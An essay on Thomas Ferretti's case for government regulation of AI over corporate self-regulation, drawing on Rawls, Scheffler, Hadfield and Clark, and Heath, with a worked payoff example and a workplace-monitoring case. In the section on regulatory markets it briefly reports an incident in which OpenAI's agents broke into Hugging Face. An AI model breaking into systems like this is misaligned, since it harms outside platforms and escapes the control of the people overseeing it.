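# Thomas Ferretti's case for government regulation of AI over self-regulation

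## Ferretti's background and the ideas he built on, to 2020

Thomas Ferretti is a political philosopher who works on the ethics of business and of artificial intelligence (AI). His main contribution to the debate over AI is the argument, made in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* (Ferretti, 2021), that governments are in many cases the right bodies to set ethical standards for AI and enforce them by law. He also argued that where the law is missing, a company's first ethical duty is to help governments write it. The journal *Moral Philosophy and Politics* published the paper online in 2021 and in print in 2022. Most of the framework predates the AI debate and comes from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) reshaped political philosophy, and Samuel Scheffler, a later philosopher in the same liberal tradition.

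Ferretti studied philosophy at the University of Montreal and took his doctorate at the University of Louvain in Belgium in 2016. His dissertation covered theories of justice, economic inequality and the distributive impact of worker cooperatives, which are firms owned and run by their workers. According to his University of Greenwich staff profile, *Dr Thomas Ferretti*, he then held a two-year fellowship at the University of Toronto and the London School of Economics (LSE), taught at the LSE from 2018 to 2023, and moved to Greenwich. He came to AI from his doctoral interest in how law and ownership shape companies, and how that affects the people who have least. At the LSE he also designed an online course on the ethics of AI with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, and he has since worked on employees' privacy.

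His argument depends on the distinction between self-regulation and hard regulation. Self-regulation means rules that firms or industries write for themselves and that no public authority enforces, such as a company's published promise to use AI fairly, checked by its own staff. Hard regulation means legally binding rules that a public authority enforces. An early example that touches AI is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Under it, an organisation that decides on someone's credit or benefits by automated means must give that person "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a public authority can fine it if it does not.

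Legislatures and regulators lack the technical knowledge to turn what the public wants into workable requirements, while relying too much on self-regulation leaves AI companies unaccountable to democratic demands. To address both problems, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed in *Regulatory Markets* that governments make companies buy regulatory services from private regulators. Ferretti takes a more traditional approach, in which government keeps the power to decide and companies supply the knowledge.

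### Rawls and the basic structure

Rawls's theory of justice is about a society's main institutions, which he called the basic structure. In *The Basic Structure as Subject*, Rawls (1978) defined it as the way these institutions fit together into one system, assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of the advantages gained through cooperation. It includes the constitution, the family, the legal forms of property and the organisation of the economy. Rawls's principles of justice apply to this system and do not directly govern individuals' conduct. One of them, the difference principle, requires institutions to allow only those economic inequalities that most benefit the worst-off. It applies to a tax code or a labour law, but not to the price one shopkeeper charges for bread.

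Cheng (2020), in a doctoral thesis on Rawls and his critic G. A. Cohen, reconstructs the two reasons Rawls gave for singling institutions out. Institutions affect people's whole lives, including their characters, and fair dealings between individuals are not enough to make a society fair. For example, even if every contract in a labour market is honest and voluntary, property may gather in a few hands over some decades, and the next generation of workers will then bargain from a weak position. Rawls called the fair conditions lost in this way background justice. Only institutions that keep correcting for such changes, for instance through taxation or schooling, can preserve it. Martin (2016), in *A non-ideal global basic structure*, adds that leaving this task to institutions protects liberty, since nobody then has to devise rules of justice for every private bargain.

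That leaves the question of how citizens who disagree about religion, morality and the good life can settle on institutions. A country can have only one law on abortion or on a national church, whatever its people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* separates the question of why it is legitimate to force one law on everybody from the question of why people would willingly obey a law that others with different values helped make. Rawls thought that conscientious people answer hard questions differently because they have lived different lives, not because they are ignorant or selfish, and that they will go on disagreeing in a free society. He concluded that nobody may use the law to impose a whole worldview, even a true one. On his account, political power is legitimate when it follows a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably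 be expected to endorse. The principles behind it have to come from ideas that citizens of a democracy already share, such as that society should be a fair system of cooperation.

Ferretti adopts this idea in a looser form. In his University of Greenwich profile, he writes that people should be free to live by their own beliefs while social and economic institutions follow public standards that rest on "consensus or compromise". Rawls would have objected to "compromise", because he did not want principles of justice to be a bargain among whatever worldviews happen to exist. The difference matters for AI. A philosopher can try to work out by reasoning alone which constitutional essentials free and equal citizens could accept. But a more specific question, such as what a social media company should count as hate speech, has several defensible answers, and Ferretti wants real democratic procedures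 to choose among them.

### Scheffler's division of moral labour

Scheffler starts from a conflict in ordinary life. People have strong reasons to look after their own children, friends and projects, and within broad limits nobody blames them for doing so when they could have helped a stranger instead. People also care about justice and equality, which concern everyone in a society. Scheffler holds that neither set of values derives from the other, so a theory that reduces one to the other is mistaken.

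He also argues that no feasible rules of personal conduct could by themselves guarantee that a complex modern economy treats its members fairly, as Porter (2011) explains in *Equality and Tradition*, a review of Scheffler's book of that name. A shopper cannot work out how each purchase affects the prospects of people she will never meet, and a rule that required her to would leave her little time for anything else.

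So Scheffler gives the two sets of values to different agents. Institutions are responsible for securing justice, by distributing benefits and burdens and correcting the results when they drift from it. Individuals have to support just institutions and obey their rules. In *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a Justice Everywhere blog post on his AI paper, Ferretti gives the examples of voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights, and he assigns businesses the same role as individuals. Rawls also holds that individuals have a duty to help create just institutions where none exist, which becomes important when the law has gaps.

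In return, individuals do not have to weigh the justice of the whole society in every choice. They can pursue their own aims knowing, as Rawls put it, that "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made" elsewhere. A nurse can spend her savings on her daughter's violin lessons without first asking whether some other child needs the money more. In the 2005 symposium by Scheffler and Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler called the division of moral labour a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denied that it was a defence of economic self-interest. The freedom it gives individuals depends on institutions actually making those corrections.

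Cohen thought the arrangement placed too few demands on the well-off. Suppose a talented professional will work less unless she is paid more. She breaks no law, and the difference principle may justify her high salary because the worst-off would lose if she cut her hours. But the salary is necessary only because she insists on it. Cohen wanted an egalitarian ethos to guide personal choices as well as institutions. Scheffler replies that different values govern personal life. Cheng finds this unconvincing because Cohen already accepts that values are plural and that people may favour themselves to a reasonable extent, so pluralism alone does not show why justice should not apply to personal conduct. Cheng instead defends Rawls on the grounds that free citizens will reasonably disagree about how to live, and a liberal society cannot demand that all of them live as egalitarians.

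Neither defence applies to a corporation without further argument. A company has no family and no conception of the good life, so its freedom to pursue profit needs another justification, perhaps the efficiency of markets or the liberty of its owners and workers. Rawls did apply his scheme to associations as well as individuals, but it fits churches and universities more easily than Facebook. The difficulty of extending these defences to companies matters less for Ferretti because he rests his own defence mainly on governments being better able than private agents to decide legitimately, secure compliance and coordinate. He also acknowledges Liam Murphy's and Onora O'Neill's objections to the division of moral labour.

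### The platform economy article

Before he published on AI, Ferretti applied this way of thinking to companies such as Uber. In *A liberal egalitarian perspective on the platform economy*, published in the *Journal of Social Philosophy*, Ferretti (2020) asked whether governments should soften the effects of such companies on inequality or change the kind of organisation that runs them. He used a recognisably Rawlsian standard, that regulation should respect principles of justice and do as much as possible for the least advantaged.

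Ferretti distinguishes two kinds of business often grouped together as the "sharing economy". One is the club, such as Zipcar, whose members pay to use a car instead of owning one. Information technology makes shared use easier to manage, so the same pool of cars can serve more members at a lower price each. He thinks clubs mostly help poorer people. Governments have little reason to change who runs them and might only need to subsidise memberships, support service points in poorer neighbourhoods and teach digital skills.

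Platforms such as Uber create a market by pooling information about suppliers and customers, which makes it cheap to hire outside contractors for work that a firm's own employees used to do. Ferretti lists three ways this change can hurt the worst-off in *Should Uber Become a Worker Cooperative?*, his summary of the article in Justice Everywhere. Precarious jobs replace good ones, and contractors bear the risk of a slow week. Workers who have to change occupation pay for the transition. Existing regulations and social protections stop working as they did.

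A government that follows Ferretti's "mitigating strategy" leaves the platforms as they are and compensates the losers through redistributive taxation, retraining, public investment in the labour market and social protections adapted to contract work. A government that follows the "organisational strategy" does all this and also tries to change who runs the platforms. It might subsidise cooperatives of contractors and users so that they can outcompete investor-owned firms. It might also require platforms to let users take their reputational data to rival services, so that a driver who switches keeps years of good ratings.

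Ferretti leans towards the second, organisational strategy for platforms but raises a serious difficulty for it. Liberals presume in favour of freedom, so they can accept an intrusive policy only if justice requires it. If taxes and retraining would do as much for the worst-off, or if cooperatives turn out to be inefficient, the case for intervening in ownership fails. He outlines the kind of argument that would answer this objection, and concludes that the strategy could be justified but that more research is needed to show it. This is a restrained conclusion for someone who wrote a doctorate on cooperatives, and probably the right one, since much of the dispute is empirical.

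The article leads fairly directly to Ferretti's argument about AI. Neither strategy relies on Uber's goodwill. He treats the effects of a new technology as a problem for public institutions, and even a company's legal form as something a society may choose. This fits with Rawls, who included property and the organisation of the economy in the basic structure. In a July 2021 post for the LSE Business Review, Ferretti recommended much the same policies to mitigate the effects of automation, namely unemployment benefits, retraining and public investment. He also raised a concern about power, because those who control AI can do things that others cannot, which widens the gap if they were already powerful.

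The objection he raised to his own argument also applies to AI. If companies' voluntary rules would protect people just as well, a liberal should hesitate to impose binding ones. Ferretti therefore has to show that self-regulation falls short. By 2020, when he presented the AI paper at an LSE seminar, there was a good deal of it to examine.

### Voluntary principles and "ethics washing", 2016 to 2020

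In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, a body for developing good practice. Researchers who met at Asilomar in California in January 2017 agreed on 23 principles. Google published its own principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. An expert group set up by the European Commission issued *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. That year Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena identified 84 such documents. They found that the documents converged on a few main values, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but diverged on what these meant and how to put them into practice. The principles therefore cannot settle things by themselves, because somebody still has to choose between the interpretations.

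AI ethics was also becoming a job. At the start of 2019, a large consultancy named "AI ethicist" as an essential post for companies, according to IDEES's *Thinking About 'Ethics' in the Ethics of AI* (2020). Meanwhile, lawmakers mostly held back from binding rules for technologies they felt they did not yet understand well enough.

In late March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider hard questions about its use of AI. Employees petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google closed the council in early April, little more than a week after announcing it. Google had chosen the members and could dismiss them, but a company would find it harder to get rid of a statutory regulator it disliked.

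Critics called this "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing, meaning that a company talks about ethics to look responsible and avoid binding law. In April 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge against the European guidelines, which he had helped to write, because the expert group had given up its "red lines", the uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Sloane, in *Making artificial intelligence socially just*, a post on an LSE blog, argued that the focus on ethics was not enough and listed other proposals, such as audits of algorithms, a citizen jury on AI and stronger regulation. Tafani (2022) later made a stronger charge in *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, arguing that talk of AI ethics serves the powerful by replacing political struggle with the promise of technology, and that the remedy is law.

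Ferretti's objection to self-regulation does not depend on this suspicion, and companies' motives are hard to prove. His objection applies even to a company that sincerely believes in its code, because that company still has no right to decide for everyone what counts as hate speech and cannot make its competitors follow the code. Ferretti does not dismiss ethical principles. In his 2021 post, he cited the Montreal Declaration, a voluntary statement on responsible AI that grew out of public consultation, as an example of a legitimate way to choose them.

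## The case for government regulation, 2020 to 2022

Ferretti judges any system of AI rules by three standards and argues that governments are better able than companies to meet them. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument in Ferretti's paper runs roughly like this:

1. Principles of AI ethics should get their authority from legitimate democratic processes.
2. Compliance with the principles should be stable, so that people can rely on it.
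3. Putting the principles into practice should be as efficient as possible.
4. In many cases, governments that pass and enforce binding law can do all this better than private agents can.
5. So in many cases hard regulation is the best instrument for making AI develop ethically.

Few companies would openly reject the standards, so the dispute is over whether governments are better than they are at meeting them. Ferretti argues that governments are the best instruments, but only "in principle (if not yet in practice)". Unlike companies, governments can hold elections, run courts and raise taxes. Ferretti does not claim that any particular government was using these powers well in 2021, so one badly drafted privacy law would not refute his argument.

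The qualification also risks comparing governments at their best with companies as they are. Companies at their best would mostly keep their promises without any threat of punishment, so the argument about compliance would be much weaker. The argument about legitimacy would still hold, because even a perfectly honest company has no mandate from the public. Ferretti's arguments about compliance and efficiency depend on actual governments being reasonably competent.

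### Facebook and democratic legitimacy

Ferretti's example for legitimacy is content moderation on Facebook. Layers of neural networks classify every post and picture, and the system then shows it or takes it down as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said in March 2021 that AI did more than 95% of its hate speech removals, according to AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation*. The figure doesn't measure how much hate speech the system missed or how many harmless posts it took down.

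Suppose a user writes that a certain religion is bad for women. Some readers will see an attack on believers, and others will see ordinary criticism. Whoever writes the moderation rule settles this disagreement for everyone on the platform. Ferretti worries that taking down posts that many people consider harmless could undermine free speech, because the big platforms now amplify or censor so much of it. He concludes in Justice Everywhere that Facebook's principles "should perhaps be selected through legitimate decision procedures".

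Ferretti thinks governments can make controversial decisions legitimate through democratic procedures, and can secure publicity, transparency and accountability better than companies can. Even if Facebook hired excellent ethicists, it would lack that legitimacy, because the people it overrules have no vote on who runs the company. Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) add that law gives people who disagree about free speech a shared place to voice dissent, whereas moderation by AI lacks adequate ways to contest its norms. People who dislike a statute can challenge it in court or campaign for its repeal, but a user whose post is removed can mostly just appeal to the company.

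Facebook tried to address this with its Oversight Board, an outside panel that began taking cases in October 2020 and can overrule the company on individual posts. But Facebook set up the panel itself and can ignore its advice on general policy, so the public gets more explanation of the company's decisions but no say in them.

A more serious worry is that governments make dangerous censors. A democratic majority may want to silence a minority, and constitutions protect speech partly to prevent that. Ferretti's argument therefore gives more support to laws about how platforms moderate content than to an official list of forbidden opinions. The European Union's Digital Services Act is an example of the former. As Hadfield and Clark describe it, platforms must disclose more about how their recommendation systems work, and the largest must offer at least one alternative to algorithmic recommendations.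 They count this as democratic regulation because legislators decided for themselves what behaviour was unacceptable.

### Privacy and stable compliance

Once a society has chosen its principles, companies have to follow them even when that costs money. Ferretti's example is privacy. In his LSE post, he warned that AI makes it easier to exploit large sets of sensitive data, such as medical records, and that facial recognition can enable widespread surveillance. Patients cannot take back leaked records, so a privacy policy that a company drops when profits fall gives them little protection. Ferretti argues that governments have "safer coercive mechanisms" for securing reliable compliance. Presumably he means that public authorities punish under published rules and courts can review their actions, whereas boycotts and industry blacklists lack these safeguards.

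An invented example, not Ferretti's own, illustrates why good intentions may not be enough. Two firms analyse medical records. Each can adopt a safeguard, such as an outside check on who opens the records, at a cost of 3. Each firm's safeguard makes patients more willing to share their records with the whole industry, which raises each firm's profit by 2. The table gives firm A's profit first and firm B's second.

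| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not adopt** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B adopts the safeguard, A earns 1 by adopting it too and 2 by not adopting it. If B does not adopt it, A loses 1 by adopting it and breaks even by not adopting it. Either way, A is better off by 1 if it does not adopt the safeguard, and the same is true of B. So neither adopts it and both earn nothing, although each would have earned 1 if both had adopted it. Publishing a promise to adopt the safeguard does not change these payoffs. A conscientious firm can still adopt it alone, but it then loses money while its rival profits, and it may go out of business within a few years.

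A fine changes the decision if a firm expects it to cost more than the 1 it gains by not adopting. The expected cost is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The fine must exceed 4 if the regulator catches one offender in four, and 20 if it catches one in twenty. A fine of 20 is ten times the most that either firm can earn in this example. A small firm might go bankrupt before paying that, so a government cannot always make up for a shortage of inspectors with larger fines.

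Ferretti's argument about stability therefore depends on whether a government can enforce its law. Without enforcement, the two firms are in the same position as under the voluntary promise, except that a firm that obeys the law anyway loses money. Hadfield and Clark mention the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. They write that federal oversight of its certification was "grossly underfunded and inadequate", and government inspectors had repeatedly reported the weakness before the crashes.

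Companies can sometimes police each other without a government. Suppose the two firms face the same choice every year, and each permanently stops using the safeguard once it catches the other cheating. Cheating brings a profit of 2 once and nothing afterwards, while complying brings 1 every year. A firm will comply if it values next year's profit at more than half of this year's. But this works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and most misuse of private data happens out of sight. A regulator that can demand records has a much better chance of finding it.

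The history of voluntary codes partly supports Ferretti's case. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, observe that organisations adopted a "staggering number" of non-binding codes, which seemingly failed to improve their practice. This is evidence against relying on codes alone, though it does not show how well any particular law would have worked.

### Automation and efficient coordination

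Ferretti illustrates efficiency with who gains and who loses from automation. In his 2021 post he argued that automation lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend elsewhere, and that the new demand keeps people in work. But the people who lose their jobs often don't get the new ones, and somebody has to decide what they should receive and who should pay for it.

A company is in a poor position to do this. One that sells translation software, for example, might take work from freelance translators in dozens of countries without employing any of them or knowing who they are. An employer that replaces its own clerks knows who they are and could retrain them, but if it retrains them as bookkeepers while another firm is automating bookkeeping, it wastes their time and its money. A company that pays for all this by itself also takes on a cost that its competitors avoid, as in the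 example of the two firms.

Ferretti answers that governments can better centralise information and coordination, which he considers indispensable for pursuing distributive justice efficiently. He writes that private agents who use worse means to the same end "would delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst". He seems clearly right about coordination, at least within one country. A government can tax the firms and consumers who gain from automation and support the workers who lose, whoever employed them. It cannot support the translators abroad in the same way, which is one reason the global governance of AI is a separate problem.

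The case is weaker on information. A bank that plans to automate its call centre knows this long before any ministry does, and it may have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Ferretti wants companies to give lawmakers the information they need. This is workable for planned redundancies, which the law can require employers to report. It is harder when lawmakers need to know how an AI system behaves, because officials may not know what to ask for.

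### Murphy's and O'Neill's objections

In a 1999 article, the legal philosopher Liam Murphy objected to the division of moral labour itself, denying that different fundamental principles apply to institutions and individuals. He saw institutions as tools for achieving aims that people should care about anyway, such as reducing poverty. In his view, someone living under an unjust government should give money directly to the poor if that would do more good than campaigning for better laws.

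For AI, this means a company that can encrypt a million medical records tomorrow has no reason to rank that below supporting a privacy bill that may take five years to pass. It can often do both, but lawyers, engineers and executives have limited time, and Murphy would have them spend it wherever it prevents the most injustice.

In his Justice Everywhere summary, Ferretti answers Murphy and O'Neill together by maintaining that the arguments from legitimacy, compliance and efficiency remain convincing. This answer partly succeeds against Murphy. Compliance and efficiency concern which tool works best, and Murphy could accept a division of labour on that basis. Government would then have priority only where it is the better tool, and people would have to check this case by case.

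A company that chooses the best possible rule on hate speech still lacks legitimacy, because the people bound by the rule never authorised the company to choose for them. Ferretti's reply is therefore strongest where citizens disagree about what justice requires, as they do over speech, and weakest where nearly everyone agrees and the company could act at once, as with encrypting the records.

Onora O'Neill's objection concerns weak states. In a 2001 article, she distinguished primary agents of justice, which can assign responsibilities to others and make them comply, from secondary agents, which mostly do their part by obeying the law. States are usually the primary agents, but some are too weak or unjust to fill that role, and a multinational company operating there may have money, skills and organisation that the government lacks. O'Neill thought such companies could use these capacities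 to improve justice as well as to exploit the state's weakness, and she rejected the assumption that they can only pursue profit.

In August 2018 Facebook removed the page of Myanmar's commander-in-chief, whose army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. It would have been absurd for Facebook to wait for Myanmar's government to regulate hate speech. Ferretti can accept this, since he agrees that private agents should take on more responsibility where governments are "unfair, absent, or ineffective", and his ranking of companies' first-best and second-best strategies is meant for such conditions. But his main argument then applies directly only in countries with fairly good governments, while the companies he has in mind operate almost everywhere.

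### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark agree with Ferretti that decisions about AI involve contested values and should be democratic, but they doubt that governments can turn those decisions into workable rules. For example, a legislature can easily require "human oversight" of an AI system, but it also has to specify who should oversee what, and when. Even experts can trust a system's recommendations too much. Hadfield and Clark cite some evidence that people are more likely to trust a faulty recommendation when somebody explains the model to them, so a transparency rule could backfire.

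Governments have tended to leave such details to private standard-setting bodies. Industry experts sit on these bodies' technical committees, and most work for companies that will adopt the standards. Hadfield and Clark accept this arrangement for screw threads or steam boilers, where almost everybody wants the same thing, but object to it for questions like discrimination. In November 2021 the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report with statistical measures of bias in AI. Elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, using legal concepts that no single statistic captures.

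Ferretti's case also faces the problem that a parliament can pass a binding law democratically and still leave the difficult choices to the industry. In 2023, Hadfield and Clark complained that the draft of the EU's AI Act contained no policy choices about what level of risk was acceptable. If they were right, the draft offered hard regulation without much of the democratic validation that was supposed to justify it.

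Their own proposal separates the choice of goals from the choice of methods. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate and license several private regulators. Each car company would have to hire one. The regulator might demand data from the company's vehicles and use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour before it causes a crash. Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but the government would measure the accidents among each regulator's clients and could revoke its licence if there were too many. The government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

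Much of this is compatible with Ferretti's view, since elected governments still choose the goals and the law still compels companies to take part. Hadfield and Clark disagree with him about who should do the technical work. They write that inventing new regulatory technology "is just not what the public sector is good at." They also list dependence on the industry's information among the ways companies capture their regulators, and Ferretti's approach requires that dependence.

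Private regulators may be tempted to go easy on the companies they regulate, because those companies pay them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this and cite the credit rating agencies, which no government formally oversaw before the financial crisis of 2008. They also admit that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain in a field with only two or three developers, which is close to the situation at the frontier of AI. And the scheme works best when a government can measure the outcome it wants, such as fewer car accidents. Hate speech is harder to measure because the government would first have to define it.

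Clark and Hadfield first circulated the idea in December 2019, as *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the final version in 2026. By then several American states were considering a similar idea, the independent verification organisation, an outside body of experts that tests whether AI systems meet safety standards. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed an act directing a legislative commission to study such organisations, according to Fathom (2026), a group that campaigns for them. Connecticut's legislature authorised a pilot, and Hadfield praised the decision in a Fathom press release. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 813, on 30 August and sent it to the governor, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Under the bill, the state would certify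 verifiers by January 2028.

These schemes differ somewhat from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, which would force companies to buy regulation. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* instead relies on companies that follow best practice gaining an advantage over their competitors. In the example of the two firms, that advantage would have to be worth more than 1 to each firm for the safeguard to leave it better off. It might be worth that much if hospitals refused to deal with uncertified firms.

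An act that the governor of Illinois signed on 6 July 2026 requires large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model, although an auditor who checks compliance with a statute has a narrower job than a private regulator who devises new ways to reach a public goal.

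The independence of such bodies is already a practical problem. In 2026 the evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website, METR used about $400,000 worth of AI model access that OpenAI provided free, and the model came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. METR may well have reached the right conclusions, but it depended on the company under investigation for its main tool.

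## What AI firms owe when the law is adequate and when it is not

Ferretti argues that companies should obey adequate regulation where it exists. Where it does not exist yet, their priority should be to help governments build it, which he calls the first-best strategy. Self-regulation is the second-best strategy, and he writes in Justice Everywhere that it can become permissible only when the first-best strategy "is not possible".

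Ferretti thinks governments have the advantage in legitimacy, stable compliance and efficiency, and companies can help with each. They can work to make a government more legitimate where it lacks legitimacy, support binding laws that quickly cover the whole industry, and give lawmakers the information they need to update the rules. A company that spends a million dollars on an internal ethics board and nothing on getting a good law passed therefore has its priorities wrong, even if the board does useful work.

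### Whether self-regulation is ever a duty

If self-regulation is permitted but not required, a company with no law to obey and no government to help would apparently be free to do nothing. Ferretti probably doesn't mean this, since he thinks obeying the law is not enough where governments fail. In a 2022 post, *Is Ethics Really Good for Business?*, he asks whether business leaders must sometimes sacrifice profit to respect their ethical obligations. He calls the question hard and does not say when they must.

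In the post, Ferretti mainly argues against the belief that ethical companies earn more. When he asked his finance students whether ethical investing brings higher returns, about half raised their hands, but he finds no solid evidence that it does. In a 2018 McKinsey study, companies in the top quarter for executive diversity were 15–35% more likely to beat their industry's median profitability than companies in the bottom quarter. But profitable companies may have more money to spend on diversity. Ferretti adds that a company that values good conduct only as a strategy will stop investing in it once doing so is no longer profitable. If he is right, the most important self-regulation costs companies money, so competition discourages it.

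The division of moral labour suggests a way to settle whether self-regulation is a duty, although Ferretti does not spell it out in his summary. Under this division, people don't have to make the whole society fair, but they still have a duty not to wrong the people they deal with. The nurse may spend her savings on her daughter's violin lessons, but she may not steal the violin. Likewise, a company that knows its diagnostic software misses tumours in one group of patients has to fix the software or warn the hospitals, whatever the law says. Retraining the workers its customers lay off contributes to justice in society at large, so "permissible" seems about right for that, rather than required.

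Ferretti writes that until governments update the rules businesses "seem to have no choice but to self-regulate". He seems to recognise that his ranking would be absurd if read literally, since it would forbid a company to regulate itself as long as it could still campaign for a law. He is right that companies have no choice, because a company that has released a product has already decided what data to keep and whom to sell to, and so is following some rule of its own, even if nobody has written it down. While a legislature is still drafting the law, the company can at least publish that rule and avoid building its business around a practice that lawmakers may soon ban. Otherwise it will have a strong reason to fight the law it is supposed to be helping with.

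### Market failures and justice failures

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath gives a more detailed account of what companies owe beyond the law, called the market failures approach. He starts by asking why a society should let companies pursue profit, and answers that it promotes efficiency. Companies that compete for customers push prices towards the level at which supply meets demand, so less labour and material goes into things people don't want. On this view, the pursuit of profit is justified because it tends to make some people better off without making others worse off, not because shareholders have a special moral claim to profit.

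Markets only work well under certain conditions, for instance that buyers know what they are buying and that producers bear the costs they cause. If a factory dumps waste in a river, people downstream bear part of the cost, so the product is too cheap and the factory makes too much of it. The law should prevent such market failures, but enforcement is expensive and lawmakers miss things. Heath therefore holds that companies must not profit from market failures even where the law allows it. Among other things, they should not shift costs onto outsiders, exploit their customers' ignorance, put up barriers to new competitors or oppose regulation that would correct a market's defects. Few companies meet this standard, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary advertising.

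An efficient market can still leave some people very poor. Heath assigns that problem to the state, based on an argument from welfare economics. Under idealised assumptions, a government can reach any efficient outcome, including a fairly equal one, by redistributing what people start with and then letting them trade. Companies can then focus on efficiency while the state handles equality.

Abraham Singer, a business ethicist sympathetic to Heath, replies that states fall short of the ideal too. He calls it a justice failure when a state does not take the steps towards justice that it could take. Singer argues that since Heath does not let companies behave as if markets were perfect, he should not let them behave as if the welfare state were perfect either. Companies should avoid profiting from injustice or making it worse, and ideally help to put it right.

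Suppose a bank's AI system correctly predicts that borrowers from one district default more often, because employers have discriminated against people from that district for decades. Charging them higher interest may be efficient, since the price reflects the risk. If so, Heath's efficiency standard gives the bank no reason to hold back, but Singer's addition does. Singer's addition doesn't determine how much the bank should give up, and a bank that ignored default risk altogether would soon fail.

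Ferretti seems to draw little on either Singer or Heath. In his Justice Everywhere summary, he uses the term "justice failure", in quotation marks, for situations where governments fall short, but he does not name Singer or adopt Singer's rule against profiting from injustice. He does not mention Heath in the summary or the 2022 post. In the post, he relies on the political scientist David Vogel, who concluded that "governments remain essential to improving corporate behavior". It would therefore be a mistake to call the market failures approach Ferretti's own.

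Heath and Singer's practical advice mostly limits how a company may make money, whereas Ferretti's focuses on what political goals it should pursue. Heath forbids companies to obstruct good regulation, and Ferretti wants them to promote it. These positions are compatible, and adding some of Heath's prohibitions would probably improve Ferretti's. Without them, a company could campaign for a good law while making as much money as possible from its absence.

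### Political corporate social responsibility

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the idea that companies have duties to society beyond making money. Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo developed a more ambitious version, political CSR, for a world in which many companies operate beyond the reach of any effective state. They argue that such companies should do some of the governing themselves, and earn the right to do so through open discussion with the people affected. A standard example is the Forest Stewardship Council, in which timber companies, environmental groups and others jointly set rules for managing forests.

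Ferretti lists political CSR among the keywords of his AI paper, but his view differs from it in that he treats rule-making by companies as a fallback. He sees their main political task as helping to create institutions that can take over. Masconale and Sepe (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Economic and Political Objections to “Moral Capitalism”*, warning that a few powerful shareholders can use companies to bypass democratic processes, which they call "market vigilantism".

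Ferretti could still draw on political CSR when dealing with the weak or unjust states that worried O'Neill. If a company has to make its own rules, it does better to make them with the people those rules affect than with its own staff alone. He might well agree, since in his LSE post he recommended choosing principles through procedures that everyone could accept and wanted public scrutiny of how companies apply them.

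*Navigating Our Way Between Market and State*, an address to business ethicists, takes an intermediate position. It draws on Rawls's division of moral labour and treats markets as places where the state delegates oversight of goods it might otherwise provide itself. On this view, a company whose software decides who gets public housing has taken over some of the state's work, so it owes more than a company that makes video games.

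### An example: software that monitors employees

Ferretti has been working on employee privacy for some years. In 2023 he presented a paper at Louvain called "Protecting employee privacy in the age of workplace analytics". His University of Greenwich profile lists it as work in progress, along with a project to develop ethical guidelines for AI in workplaces. He also used a small British Academy grant to host a workshop at Greenwich, listed on the events site Luma as *The Ethics of AI in Workplaces*. These projects show more about his interest in the problem than his answer to it, but his ranking of duties already has implications for the companies involved.

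A hypothetical company sells employers software that logs employees' keystrokes, photographs them through their webcams, tracks the location of their phones and gives each of them a productivity score. The employees did not choose the product, and most of them can't refuse it without risking their jobs.

In a country with adequate law, the company's position is fairly simple. If the law bans webcam photographs and requires employers to tell staff what they record, the company removes the webcam feature and adds a notice that employers can use to inform staff. It can then compete on price and quality without working out for itself how much privacy a fair society would give workers.

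But somebody has to judge whether the law is adequate. According to *Imprisoned at Work* (2025), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, lawyers usually analyse monitoring as a matter of employees' control over their data, although it also affects other values, such as physical privacy and individual liberty. A country might therefore have strict data protection and still let a manager time every toilet break a warehouse worker takes. The company will be tempted to call such a law adequate because doing so saves it money. Ferretti's legitimacy standard offers some guidance. The company has a fairly good reason to defer to the law if the legislature openly considered location tracking and decided to allow it, but it cannot claim lawmakers' approval if they never thought about the issue.

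If the country has no law on monitoring but has a capable legislature, the company should tell lawmakers what its software records, which features employers use, and how often the productivity score is wrong. The error rate matters most because outsiders have little way to find it out, and it is also what the company would most like to keep private. The company should support a binding limit on monitoring that applies to its rivals too.

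In the meantime, the company still has to choose its default settings. Heath's approach applies here because job applicants often don't know how closely an employer will watch them, and a company should not profit from their ignorance. So it should refuse to sell a hidden monitoring mode. Disclosure helps less when a worker knows about the webcam and accepts it because there is no other work in town. If the state could have given that worker better options and did not, the case is closer to Singer's justice failure, and the company has a reason to leave out the webcam feature.

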